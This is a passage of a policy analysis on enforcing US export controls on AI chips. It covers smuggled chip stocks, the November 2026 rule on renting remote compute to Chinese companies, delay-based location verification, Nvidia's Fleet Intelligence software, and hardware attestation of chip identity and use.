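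The Chip Security Act would cover some older chips when they change hands abroad. The Singapore broker in the example would have to make sure the 800 H100s met the Act's requirement, but a dealer in Shenzhen who already has smuggled chips would ignore it.

Nvidia could try to pressure chip holders by refusing them updates, spare parts and warranty cover. This works on a cloud company that wants to keep Nvidia as its supplier. But the holder of a diverted chip has no warranty to lose, and a repair costs less than a tenth of the chip's price. The threat of losing warranty cover also stops working on lawful owners once their warranty expires.

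Chinese buyers pay several times the US price for B300 servers that Nvidia will not support, so they evidently disagree with its claim that using restricted chips without its support is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". The claim may become more accurate as Nvidia sells more of its computing power in large units, such as its 72-GPU system, which a workshop that can fix one card may be unable to keep running. Withholding support therefore does little to limit the use of chips now in China, but it could do more to limit the use of future systems.

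### How quickly old chips stop mattering

Leaving old chips out of a mandate matters little if they soon become obsolete, and there is some basis for thinking they will. By the ratings in Epoch AI's estimates, an A100 has about a third of the computing power of an H100 but draws more than half as much electricity, so it uses about 1.8 times as much electricity to do the same work.

In China, however, prices of older chips have risen. Tom's Hardware reports that the price of servers built on the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 by June 2026. Old chips keep their value when buyers cannot get new ones. But a high price shows only that a chip is still worth running, and old chips can remain valuable while becoming a small share of the total.

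The computing capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* (October 2026). If that pace holds, total capacity will eventually double every nine months too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the total tripled in 2025, which is slightly faster.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips amounted to 660,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. If none of these chips has a check, none wears out, no more arrive, and total computing power doubles every *d* months, their share after *t* months is the starting share multiplied by 2^(−*t*/*d*).

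| Months after end of 2025 | Share of world total, doubling every 9 months | Share of China's total, doubling every 9 months | Share of China's total, doubling every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 33% | 33% |
| 9 | 1.5% | 17% | 26% |
| 18 | 0.8% | 8% | 20% |
| 36 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% |

The smuggled chips become a tiny part of the world total within three years. Their share of China's total matters more for export controls, and that depends on how fast China can add other chips. If Huawei's output and legal imports grow slowly, the smuggled chips remain important for much longer. Keeping new chips out therefore makes the older smuggled ones more important, which partly offsets the effect of the controls.

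The absolute amount does not shrink either. Epoch AI found it comparable to all the computing power that the American AI company xAI had at the end of 2025. A falling share matters if the aim is to stop Chinese companies from matching the largest American training runs. It is less reassuring if the concern is a military project that needs a fixed amount of computing power, because that project could use the same chips in 2029.

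The assumption that no more unchecked chips arrive is also generous, because every chip sold before a mandate takes effect could be diverted later. The world total was about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, if 660,000 is 3% of it. If the total keeps doubling every nine months, it would reach about 140 million by the end of 2027, around the latest date for the Chip Security Act's requirement if the bill becomes law this month. Diverting 1% of those chips would add 1.4 million H100-equivalents to China's stock, about twice Epoch AI's estimate of all smuggling up to 2025. Software updates could add a check to many of these chips while their owners still cooperate. Without such updates, each nine-month delay would double the number of chips the mandate misses.

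### What would settle the question

Recording the manufacturing dates of a few hundred chips on sale in China every year would be especially informative, because it could show whether new ones were still arriving. With no new supply, the average age should rise by nearly a year each year, or somewhat less as the oldest chips wear out. If the average age stayed flat, smugglers would be replenishing the stock, and the stock's share would fall more slowly than in the table.

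Repair firms could report how many chips they scrap and at what age. If most H100s fail beyond repair within five years, most of those sold in 2023 will be gone by the end of 2028. If cheap repairs keep them running for ten years, they could outlast several revisions of the export rules. Nvidia could also publish how many chips sold before its November announcement now run Fleet Intelligence, which would show how much of the older stock an update can reach.

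## Whether restricted users need to move chips at all

A Chinese company can rent AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so a location check would find the chips where they are supposed to be. Until November 2026 such rentals were mostly lawful. BIS now requires a licence for large rentals, but enforcing that rule requires knowing who a data centre's customers are, who owns those customers and how much computing power each one uses.

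### Why renting did not count as exporting

Export controls apply when goods, software or technical knowledge cross a border or change hands abroad. A company that rents a chip in Malaysia receives only the results of the chip's calculations. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS reasoned similarly about software. An American company could let foreigners use a program hosted on its own server, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

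Other rules still applied to the chips on their way to the data centre. Part 744 of the export regulations restricts supplying chips to companies it names or for uses such as weapons programmes. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips are going to a third country.

For a year it was unclear whether that last requirement was still in force. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved it to a different part of the regulations, and when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided not to enforce that rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, states that it had not. Under the guidance, "bona fide" data-centre operators who otherwise follow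 the rules need not stop using or servicing the chips they have until further notice. A foreign subsidiary that acquired chips during the confusion could therefore probably keep running them, although the guidance does not define "bona fide".

None of this applied to ordinary renting. A Hangzhou company needed a licence to have chips shipped to its own data centre in Johor, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian owner nearby.

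### The November rule and the bills in Congress

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. It requires a licence to supply chips to data centres that rent to Chinese companies on a large scale, and the data centres also need a licence to start or continue such rentals. Morrison Foerster describes several features meant to make the rule hard to evade. BIS counts linked data centres as one, and the rule binds later owners who had no part in the original sale and covers American chips inside foreign-made servers.

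The threshold equals about 760 H100s, or about 300 of the faster B200s, which would fill roughly four of Nvidia's 72-GPU systems. If 760 H100s ran for 90 days at 40% of their rated speed, they would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a quarter of the 10²⁵ at which European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough computing power to train smaller models without anyone needing a licence, but not enough to train the largest ones in a reasonable time.

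Above the threshold, the Bureau of Industry and Security will decide applications case by case, which is more lenient than a presumption of denial. A Chinese company that wants H200s for its own data centre in Singapore faces that presumption, but a Singaporean data centre that wants to rent the same chips to that company does not.

The rule also applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, so it does not appear to cover chips that an American cloud company buys and uses in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would cover them by adding remote access to the export-control statute, so that BIS could require a licence for the access itself. The House has passed the bill, according to International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026), but it is not yet law. The Act would give the policy a firmer legal basis, since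 BIS's own opinions of 2009 and 2014 point against the policy and a later administration could withdraw the November rule more easily than Congress could repeal a statute.

A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, is much weaker. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, introduced it in June. Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that it would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse of their services. This would help providers that already suspect misuse but worry about the legal risk of reporting it, but it would do nothing about providers that choose not to check for it.

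### How much Chinese companies may be renting

Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents excludes rented chips, which could be a large omission. For example, C4ADS cites reports that Megaspeed is the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, and McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, notes that the company is suspected of selling remote access to Chinese companies.

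For remote access, the roughly 86,000 GPUs that Nvidia found at Megaspeed matter more than the 50,000 it could not find, which have been the focus of public discussion. If the GPUs it found are the same mix of models as the missing ones, they amount to about 190,000 H100-equivalents, or 250 times the new rule's threshold. If Chinese companies had rented all of them, this one provider would have given them computing power equal to nearly 30% of Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025. That is an upper limit, because Megaspeed may have had other customers. Even if a full count of Megaspeed's chips showed that none had been diverted, it would not show whether Chinese companies had used them remotely.

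Other evidence shows that there was demand, but not how much. International Business Times reported on 12 November, a week before the rule took effect, that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure Nvidia capacity abroad while they still could. The B300s offered for resale after the rule took effect also suggest demand.

### Chinese-owned companies in California

The licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies applies only outside the United States, so Nvidia can sell to such a company's American subsidiary as it would to any domestic customer. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026), published on 25 November, identified at least two such customers. AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026) names them as RiCloud AI and Aivres, both of which have Nvidia partner status. The US government accuses neither of wrongdoing.

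Nvidia lists RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose, as a preferred partner, which gives it priority access to the most advanced chips and to technical support (Faisal, 2026, *CBS Investigation*). CBS used corporate filings to trace RiCloud's ownership to a Chinese parent, Yuxing InfoTech, but Nvidia classes the sales as domestic in its own filings. A second company changed its name after the US government blacklisted its parent (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *based firms with Chinese owners buying advanced Nvidia's most advanced chips*).

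CBS also found that some of these Chinese-owned companies had leased or sold chips to others in Southeast Asia, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports. A deal's legality would depend on its date and on who received the chips. A Chinese-owned company in California would have needed a licence to ship chips to its own branch in Malaysia, but it might not have needed one to sell them to an independent Malaysian company before November 2026. Leases are harder to classify, because the Chinese-owned company still owns the chips after they leave the country.

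The investigation is better evidence that this route exists than of how widely it is used. A company in Southeast Asia that leases chips from California may rent them to local hospitals or to a laboratory in Beijing, and only its customer list would show which. But the investigation does show that Chinese owners can enter the supply chain before any export, when neither an export licence nor the Chip Security Act's checks would apply.

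### A chip that passes every location check

Suppose a Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor has a BIS licence for 4,000 H100s and has promised to rent them to local banks and universities. A landmark server in Singapore pings every chip once a day and gets replies within two milliseconds, so the chips are at most 300 kilometres away. An inspector visits and counts 4,000 working chips with the right serial numbers.

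Meanwhile the data centre rents half of them, 2,000 chips, to the Singapore branch of a Hangzhou company. Their combined TPP is about 32 million, well over the threshold, so the data centre needs a new licence, which it doesn't have. The location check works perfectly but doesn't detect this violation, and a check accurate to three metres wouldn't either.

Three other methods could notice the problem, if they had the right information:

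| Method | What it could notice | What it would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Usage attestation | 2,000 chips working together on one large job for weeks | Which customer was using each chip, and what the licence allows |
| Customer checks | The Singapore branch has a parent in Hangzhou | Who owns each customer, and whether the customer is renting on behalf of someone else |
| Audit of capacity sold | Half the computing time went to one customer, or to none in the accounts | The total computing time available and each customer's share of it |

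With usage attestation, the chip's signed readings would show what kind of work it did, but not for whom. A large training job is suspicious if the licence lists only a university's small experiments, but much less so if the customer might be a Malaysian bank training its own model. The readings could be more useful for enforcing the November rule's exemption for recommender systems, since someone will have to distinguish a shop's recommendation engine from a language model.

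BIS now expects data centres to check whether Chinese companies own their customers, directly or indirectly. Avellar and Grunewald propose stricter checks for high-risk customers, with software that searches corporate filings for concealed owners, and rate this approach as moderately effective. They consider it good for screening customers before a sale but not for monitoring them continuously, so a cloud company would have to repeat it whenever a customer changed hands. They also suggest comparing a customer's stated use with its line of business, but rate this as less effective.

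Complex ownership can defeat even a diligent provider's checks on its customers. C4ADS could not say for certain whether Megaspeed's owners have ties to China. Some providers will also have little desire to find out who their customers are. At a hypothetical $2 per chip per hour, the Hangzhou company's 2,000 H100s would earn the Johor data centre $35 million a year. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want accredited outsiders to audit the checks.

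Their third method, the compute provisioning audit, checks how much capacity a cloud company has supplied to each customer. The Johor data centre's 4,000 chips can supply 2.88 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its accounts show 1.3 million hours sold to banks and universities, and its logs show 140,000 hours idle, then 1.44 million hours are unaccounted for, which is what 2,000 chips would supply in a month. The audit would expose a customer whom the data centre had left out of its books. If the customer was in the books under a respectable name, the auditor would still need an ownership check to find out who was behind it. The auditor would also have to trust the logs, though signed usage readings from the chips could provide a total independent of the data centre's records.

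Avellar and Grunewald rate provisioning audits as moderately effective, relatively invasive and new to export control. But the audits have some precedent in an approval scheme BIS created in 2024, which lets trusted foreign data centres receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Members must send BIS an inventory of their chips twice a year and describe how they are using their computing power (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). Under the November rule, American companies that want the exemption for Malaysia and the other four countries must report monthly (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). BIS could add a breakdown of capacity by customer to either report. The main drawback would be the loss of confidentiality, because a cloud company's customers may not want a foreign government to know how much computing power they buy.

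### A gap in the rules or a tolerable arrangement

Gottheimer says remote access lets adversaries "dodge our export controls by simply renting what they can't buy". The November rule rests on the same idea. BIS argues that Chinese companies could use rented chips to train models that support weapons development, cyber-espionage or disinformation. Training those models in Johor instead of Shenzhen would not make them less capable.

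The argument for tolerating some rentals is that the chips' owner can end them. A smuggled B300 in Shenzhen may run for years, and US officials can't stop it. A rented one belongs to a company that probably wants to buy more Nvidia chips and so has a reason to cooperate with BIS. BIS uses this incentive when it threatens "future export restrictions" against data centres that keep serving Chinese customers without a licence. The rent also goes to a company outside China, and a licensed provider could tell BIS how much computing power its Chinese customers use.

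Cutting off access to rented chips would immediately interrupt a chatbot that runs on them, but it would stop a company from training a model only if it happened before the training ended. After that, the company could download the finished model. If a prohibited 90-day training job starts at a random point between two half-yearly reports, the next report is on average three months away, so BIS would learn of the job just as it was finishing. With monthly reports the average wait is about two weeks, and BIS could stop the job with five-sixths of the work undone.

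For training, supporters of tolerance need reports more than twice a year on who is using the capacity. The rule's 90-day transition period has the same weakness, since that may be long enough to finish training a model.

Refusing every licence would also carry a risk, because Chinese companies might buy smuggled chips instead, which would give them computing power that nobody could later cut off.

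### Whether rented chips replace smuggled ones

The November rule could help to answer this, because many existing rentals will need a licence or have to end by mid-February 2027. If Chinese companies treat rented and smuggled chips as substitutes, those that lose their rentals should try to buy more smuggled chips, which should raise their price in China. B300 rents inside China have risen since the rule came in. But the same rule made it harder to ship chips to five countries, including several on known smuggling routes, and Nvidia imposed its monitoring software on foreign neoclouds eleven days later. Either change could raise prices in China even if nobody switched from renting to buying.

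Quantities would be better evidence. BIS will receive licence applications from data centres that want to keep their Chinese customers, and it could publish the total computing power involved without naming anyone. Suppose those applications, together with rentals that ended, showed that Chinese companies had lost access to 100,000 H100-equivalents abroad. If smuggling then rose by 30,000 H100-equivalents above its earlier trend, it would have replaced 30% of the loss, and the rule would still have reduced China's access by 70,000. If smuggling replaced the whole loss, Chinese companies would have as much computing power as before, but on chips that no foreign landlord could switch off.

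Because recommender systems are exempt, companies that rent chips mainly for that purpose can keep renting them, which makes these companies a useful comparison for those that train language models. If only the language-model companies start approaching smugglers more often after February, the likely reason is that they lost their rentals. If both groups do, something else is probably driving demand.

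Renting was probably never an option for some buyers. Most of the Chinese universities and institutes that C4ADS found buying restricted chips have ties to the government and the defence industry, and they may not want to run sensitive work in a data centre under a foreign government's jurisdiction. C4ADS could repeat its search of procurement records in 2027. If these institutions bought about as many chips as before while commercial demand for smuggled chips rose sharply, that would suggest renting had been replacing smuggling for companies but not for the military users BIS worries about most.

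## Whether a chip's location can be verified

A signed and timed reply can prove that a chip is outside China if a trusted server is close enough and nobody has copied the chip's key. Nvidia now offers software that uses timing this way. It is less clear how many honest owners would fail such a check, or how long it would withstand an owner trying to hide that they had diverted chips.

### From a timed reply to a distance

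The fullest public design is in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. A landmark server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its chip key and sends it back, and the server uses the time taken to calculate the farthest away the chip could be. Because the number is new each time, an old reply can't be reused.

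Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to reach the chip and come back, so it covers twice the distance *d*. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, then 2*d* is at most 200*t*, which gives

*d* ≤ 100 × *t* kilometres.

A chip that replies to a server in Singapore in 8 milliseconds must be within 800 kilometres of it. China's nearest point is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. The chip could be in Malaysia, western Indonesia or southern Thailand, but not in China.

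Congestion, indirect cable routes and the time the chip spends signing all lengthen the round trip. These delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never nearer. A slow reply therefore means only that the server can't rule out China, and isn't evidence that the chip is there.

The absolute physical limit is looser, at 150 × *t* kilometres, because light and radio waves travel about 1.5 times as fast through air or space as light does through glass. A regulator worried that an owner might not be using ordinary fibre would have to apply this limit. Under it, the Singapore reply would put the chip within 1,200 kilometres, which still excludes China.

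In other places the choice of limit matters more. IAPS gives the example of a data centre in Tokyo that replies to a landmark in Osaka. The round trip takes about 9.3 milliseconds on an ordinary connection. With the tighter limit, that gives a bound of 933 kilometres, which is more than twice the true distance but barely rules out China. Under the looser limit, the bound grows to about 1,400 kilometres and includes part of the Chinese coast, so an honest owner in Tokyo would fail the check. Based on some experiments with real connection times, IAPS thinks that chips that are where their owners say they are might fail more than half the time under the looser limit.

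Repeating the measurement would help, because delays can only lengthen the response time and the server can use the fastest reply. If only 5% of replies were fast enough, and the delays were independent of each other, a hundred attempts would produce at least one good reply 99% of the time. Repetition helps with congestion but not with a route that is always indirect. IAPS found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai averaged 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. A reply that slow shows only that the chip is within 35,600 kilometres of the server, which doesn't rule out anywhere on Earth, since no two points are much more than 20,000 kilometres apart.

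A server can also estimate where a chip is, instead of calculating the furthest it could be, by comparing reply times at several landmarks with the normal times for each route. IAPS reports that recent methods have a median error of under 10 kilometres where landmarks are plentiful and well placed. But the estimate depends on normal network conditions, which the chip's owner can partly control. The CAIS Action Fund claims that pings could locate a chip to within about 50 miles. Guaranteeing this would require a reply within about 0.8 milliseconds, and so a landmark in or near the same city. With more distant landmarks, the result could only be an estimate.

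### Landmarks near the Chinese border

A reply rules out China only if it arrives sooner than any reply from China could. The time allowed depends on how far the landmark is from the nearest Chinese territory.

| Landmark | Distance to China | Time allowed, light in fibre | Time allowed, absolute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | About 5,000 km | 50 ms | 33 ms |
| Singapore | About 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
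| Hanoi | About 150 km | 1.5 ms | 1 ms |

A landmark server in Frankfurt can allow plenty of time for replies that take slow routes, and a few such servers could cover western Europe. In Hanoi, the reply has only 1.5 milliseconds to get through the data centre's network, the city's cables and the chip's signing process. One busy router could use up that time, and the check would then fail a chip that hadn't moved.

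A data centre in Ho Chi Minh City is much further from China than Hanoi is, but it could not use the Hanoi landmark. The landmark is about 1,100 kilometres away, so the data centre's replies would take at least 11 milliseconds. With a landmark of its own, it would have more than 8 milliseconds to reply. IAPS therefore suggests one landmark for each major city or subregion in East Asia and parts of Southeast Asia, but only several in total for a continent such as South America or Africa.

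Foster, the Illinois congressman, has described a short-range version that could work close to a border. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, he imagines a trusted device, such as an iPhone, inside the data centre. The device would track its own position and query up to 100,000 GPUs one at a time. A reply within 10 microseconds would show that a chip was within about a mile of the device.

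A trusted device on the owner's premises could establish whether the chips are in one particular building, which a landmark in another city can't do. But every microsecond a chip spends preparing its reply adds 150 metres to the upper bound on its distance, so the chip would have to reply almost instantly or take a precisely known time. Someone would also have to protect the device on site, which makes this version partly physical inspection.

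### Satellite positioning and internet addresses

Satellite positioning is far more precise, to within a few metres in good conditions. But AI Frontiers points out that the signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre. Civilian signals are also unencrypted, so a transmitter can imitate them. IAPS cites researchers who did this with about $200 of equipment, and a University of Texas team that steered an $80 million yacht off course without setting off any alarm on board. Encrypted signals exist, but mostly for military use. A more basic problem for export controls is that the receiver would belong to the chip's owner and report its own position, so BIS would have to trust equipment held by the person it was checking.

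Websites often guess a visitor's country from their internet address. The address belongs to the network connection, not to the chip, and widely sold privacy services let a user appear to be in another country.

Either method might be enough for a company that would lose a great deal if caught lying. In a delay-based check, by contrast, the landmark times the reply with its own clock. The chip's owner can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light. This check can only place the chip within hundreds of kilometres, rather than metres, but that is usually enough to tell Malaysia from China.

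### The H100 prototype and Nvidia's software

Avellar and Grunewald call the H100 prototype of a delay-based check "rudimentary" and give no error rates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* by Ansari (2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, rates software-based delay checks as "near-term", meaning they need engineering but no fundamental research. It rates versions built into the hardware with strong tamper resistance lower because they still need research and development.

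Nvidia made its own location verification software public in December 2025. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), a Reuters story, the company had already demonstrated it privately. The software measures delays in communicating with servers that Nvidia runs. An Nvidia official said the result would be about as precise as other internet-based location services, which suggests an estimate of the chip's country more than a strict limit on where the chip could be.

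Nvidia presented the product as a tool for data-centre managers. Customers would choose whether to install it, and it would show them their GPUs' power use, temperature, errors and how busy they were. Nvidia said the software could read data but not change how a GPU worked. The company planned to publish the source code of the part that customers install, so outsiders could check what data it sends.

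The finished product, Fleet Intelligence, was generally available by mid-May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). Fleet Intelligence is free. A small program on each server sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service, which checks every day, or whenever the customer asks, that each GPU is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware.

However, Nvidia offers those signed checks only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Owners of Hopper chips, the H100 and H200, can use the monitoring but not the attestation. Without attestation, the service has no cryptographic proof of which chip is sending the readings, and the program that collects them runs on a computer the owner controls. The prototype suggests that hardware is not the only reason Hopper lacks attestation, although Nvidia says Blackwell has more of the necessary security features.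 Extending attestation to Hopper would matter a good deal because Nvidia has sold millions of those chips.

Nvidia has since made the optional tool compulsory for foreign neoclouds, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses delays and other data to assess whether chips are at their authorised locations. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a similar condition for cloud companies in that region, which must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

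That is a much larger deployment than any prototype, but 100,000 chips would be under 3% of the H100s and H200s sold by the end of 2024. It also tests the software mainly on cooperative owners.

### Fingerprints instead of keys

All these checks rely on the chip key to identify the chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) tests a way to identify chips without it, using tiny manufacturing differences between chips of the same model. The many processing units in a GPU race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint. The server sends a number that changes the conditions of the race, so an old result can't be reused to answer a new request.

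The test used 24 H200s rented through a cloud marketplace, with ten runs for each of two starting numbers. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Using the better match from two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval that goes down to 98.5%.

The main obstacle is speed, because each run took about 2.9 seconds and a location check depends on milliseconds. If the running time varied by 1%, or 29 milliseconds, the bound would be uncertain by 2,900 kilometres, more than the distance from Singapore to China. Keeping the uncertainty below 800 kilometres would require predicting the running time to within about 0.3%.

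Tee and Happel also don't yet know whether a fingerprint survives transport, changes of temperature or years of use. They haven't shown that the chip is needed to produce the right answer in time, and they expect that showing this will take repeated rounds of attack and repair. The server also needs a record of each chip's fingerprints from before the sale, so the method would not easily extend to chips already abroad. For now, the method is interesting as a backup for the chip key but not as a replacement.

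### What a landmark network would cost

Published estimates put the cost of the firmware at under $1 million, but they differ on the cost of the landmark servers. IAPS estimated in 2024 that several dozen would be enough, at $1,500 to $3,000 each to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Fifty would cost about $375,000 to $1.1 million over three years. CSIS's later estimate for 100 to 500 servers, which Avellar and Grunewald also give, works out at $25,000 per server per year, roughly four to twelve times IAPS's figure for running costs.

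Even CSIS's upper figure of $12.5 million a year is only about $6 per chip when spread over two million exported chips. Investigating alarms would probably cost much more, since it takes people and travel. That may be partly why *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls the cost feasible "but non-trivial". CSET still judges pings more cost-effective than physical inspections, particularly as the number of chips grows. A landmark, unlike an inspector, can check a thousand more chips at almost no extra cost.

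### Four ways a location check can fail

Published studies describe four main types of weakness. Each breaks a different assumption behind the check.

| Weakness | Assumption it breaks | Published countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Relayed replies | Replies take ordinary routes, so their timing shows where the chip is | A strict time limit based on the speed of light, and checks on the route (IAPS) |
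| Compromised landmarks | The server is where it should be and reports true times | Well-protected servers (IAPS) and an independent operator (CSET) |
| Extracted keys | Only the original chip can sign the reply | Better key protection, or fingerprints as a second proof of identity (Tee and Happel) |
| Chips that never connect | Every chip is online and able to reply | Inspections to follow up leads (CSET) and a registry of where chips should be (Avellar and Grunewald) |

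Relayed replies are a problem mostly for location checks that rely on estimates. If the server applies the absolute limit, no relay can get a reply from Shenzhen to Singapore in 8 milliseconds, because the round trip would take about 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light in a vacuum. But this stricter test also fails more chips that are where their owners say they are, so a regulator has to balance detecting false locations against accepting true ones. More landmarks near legitimate data centres would make that trade-off easier.

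Compromised landmarks are harder to deal with, because the servers nearest China give the most useful bounds and are also the easiest for the Chinese state to reach. IAPS cites research in which attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted a chip's estimated position by about 700 kilometres. Landmark operators may also have mixed motives. Nvidia runs the servers for its own system, and a company may not be eager to discover that a large customer has been diverting chips. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers instead.

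Extracted keys seem the most serious of the four. A chip that never connects leaves a gap in the records, and a delayed reply fails the time limit. But if someone else can use the key, the signature is valid and the timing is accurate, so the check locates the key instead of the chip. Extra landmarks or a stricter time limit would not reveal the difference. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify protecting the key as the main security problem for this kind of check. They were considering governments, which are harder to defend against than a trader in Malaysia, but a smuggler's customers might have a government's help.

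If a chip never connects, the missing reply is informative only if someone knows that a reply was due. After several resales, it may be unclear who is responsible for keeping track. CSET would make a single body responsible, such as BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. That body would have to know where each chip was meant to be, even as it changed hands.

Opinions differ on how much these weaknesses matter. IAPS compares location checks to a spam filter, which is worth having even though some spam gets through, because some smugglers will make mistakes and the rest will have to spend money to avoid them. CSET agrees that the checks would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but thinks their shortcomings have received too little attention. The spam comparison fits careless smugglers better than it fits extracted keys. A spam filter doesn't certify the spam it misses as genuine,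 but a location check with a copied key would produce a record that the chip was in the right place.

### What a convincing public test would measure

CSET proposes a trial period for companies to test different methods before BIS decides whether to require any. To settle the dispute about feasibility, a trial would have to report results for honest and hostile owners separately.

The most useful figure for honest owners is the share of working chips that the check clears each day in each city. An average across cities would hide local problems, since a system could clear 99.9% of chips in Frankfurt and 60% in Hanoi. The trial should run for several months to cover cable faults, maintenance and busy periods, and should use both the fibre limit and the absolute limit.

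The organisers should also move some chips without telling the check's operators. If they moved 300 and the check flagged every one, the true miss rate would very probably be below 1%. They should record how long each alarm took, because an alarm after 60 days is much less useful than one after two days. A few landmarks could deliberately report false times to test whether the operators notice.

That would still show little about what a determined owner could do. To find out, an independent team would need its own chips, a laboratory, a fixed budget and several months to try to make a moved chip pass the location check. The organisers could keep the method secret and publish how much money and time the first success took, how much each further chip took, and how many chips the team ruined. The cost of getting each further chip to pass matters most, since a smuggler can spread a one-off expense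 over thousands of chips.

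## Whether a chip can report truthfully on its use

To pass a location check, a chip only has to prove which chip it is. Enforcing a rule about use, such as November's limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies, would require a truthful account of the chip's work. AI chips on sale today can prove their identity and firmware to a distant computer fairly well, if nobody with physical access has attacked the hardware. Proving what they have computed is much harder, and most of the proposed methods are still at the research stage.

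### From start-up to signed report

Nvidia explains attestation only in outline. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of the rest for the H100 from patents, the company's open-source drivers and their own experiments. In simplified form, there are four steps:

1. When the chip starts, a small security processor checks Nvidia's digital signature on the main firmware before loading it. The chip also records a measurement of what it loaded, a kind of fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the software.
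2. A distant computer, the verifier, sends the chip a new random number and asks for a report. The chip signs the number together with its measurements. The signing key derives from secrets that Nvidia put into the chip during manufacture.
3. The chip sends certificates along with the report. They form a chain from Nvidia's own master key to the key that signed the report, each vouching for the next, so the verifier needs to trust only Nvidia in advance.
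4. The verifier checks the signatures, compares the measurements with a list of approved values, and makes sure that Nvidia has not withdrawn any of the certificates. Nvidia offers online services for all of this.

The server's main processor, or CPU, may need checking as well as the AI chip. This matters most in confidential computing, in which the hardware hides a customer's program and data from whoever runs the machine. On systems with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the verifier checks signed reports from both the CPU and the GPU, and the GPU releases the keys for exchanging encrypted data only if the checks succeed, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

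Genuine chips sometimes fail attestation. Nvidia repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off faulty memory channels. The repaired chips work normally, but the repair changes their measurements, so attestation can fail with certain driver versions. Nvidia stresses that this is not a security flaw, but a regulator who saw only the failed check could not tell a repaired chip from one that somebody had altered.

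### Identity, firmware and workload

Identity is the easiest thing for a chip to prove, because the chip only has to keep a key secret and sign with it. Proving which firmware it runs also requires the chip to measure its software correctly and the verifier to know which versions are safe.

A firmware report also describes only one moment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study of how rival states could check each other's compliance, points out that a regulator would need to know that the approved firmware had stayed in place. It suggests asking for reports at random times, or building in a counter that advances whenever the chip runs without approved firmware.

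To prove what workload it ran, the chip would also need a reliable record of its calculations. An ordinary report might show that a particular H100 started up with approved firmware, but not whether it then spent a month training a language model or forecasting the weather.

Some facts about a workload are easier to establish than others. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between how much computing a chip did, what kind of work it was, and details such as which data or safety tests a developer used. Enforcing a limit on computing power requires knowing only the amount, while the November rule's exemption for recommender systems depends on the kind of work.

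### Counters, training logs and rechecks

The H100 already counts its arithmetic operations, memory traffic and power use, as Ansari notes, so CNAS was right that much of the measuring hardware exists. But engineers use these counters to find faults and improve performance, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can reset them. Someone checking how a chip had been used would therefore learn little from its counters.

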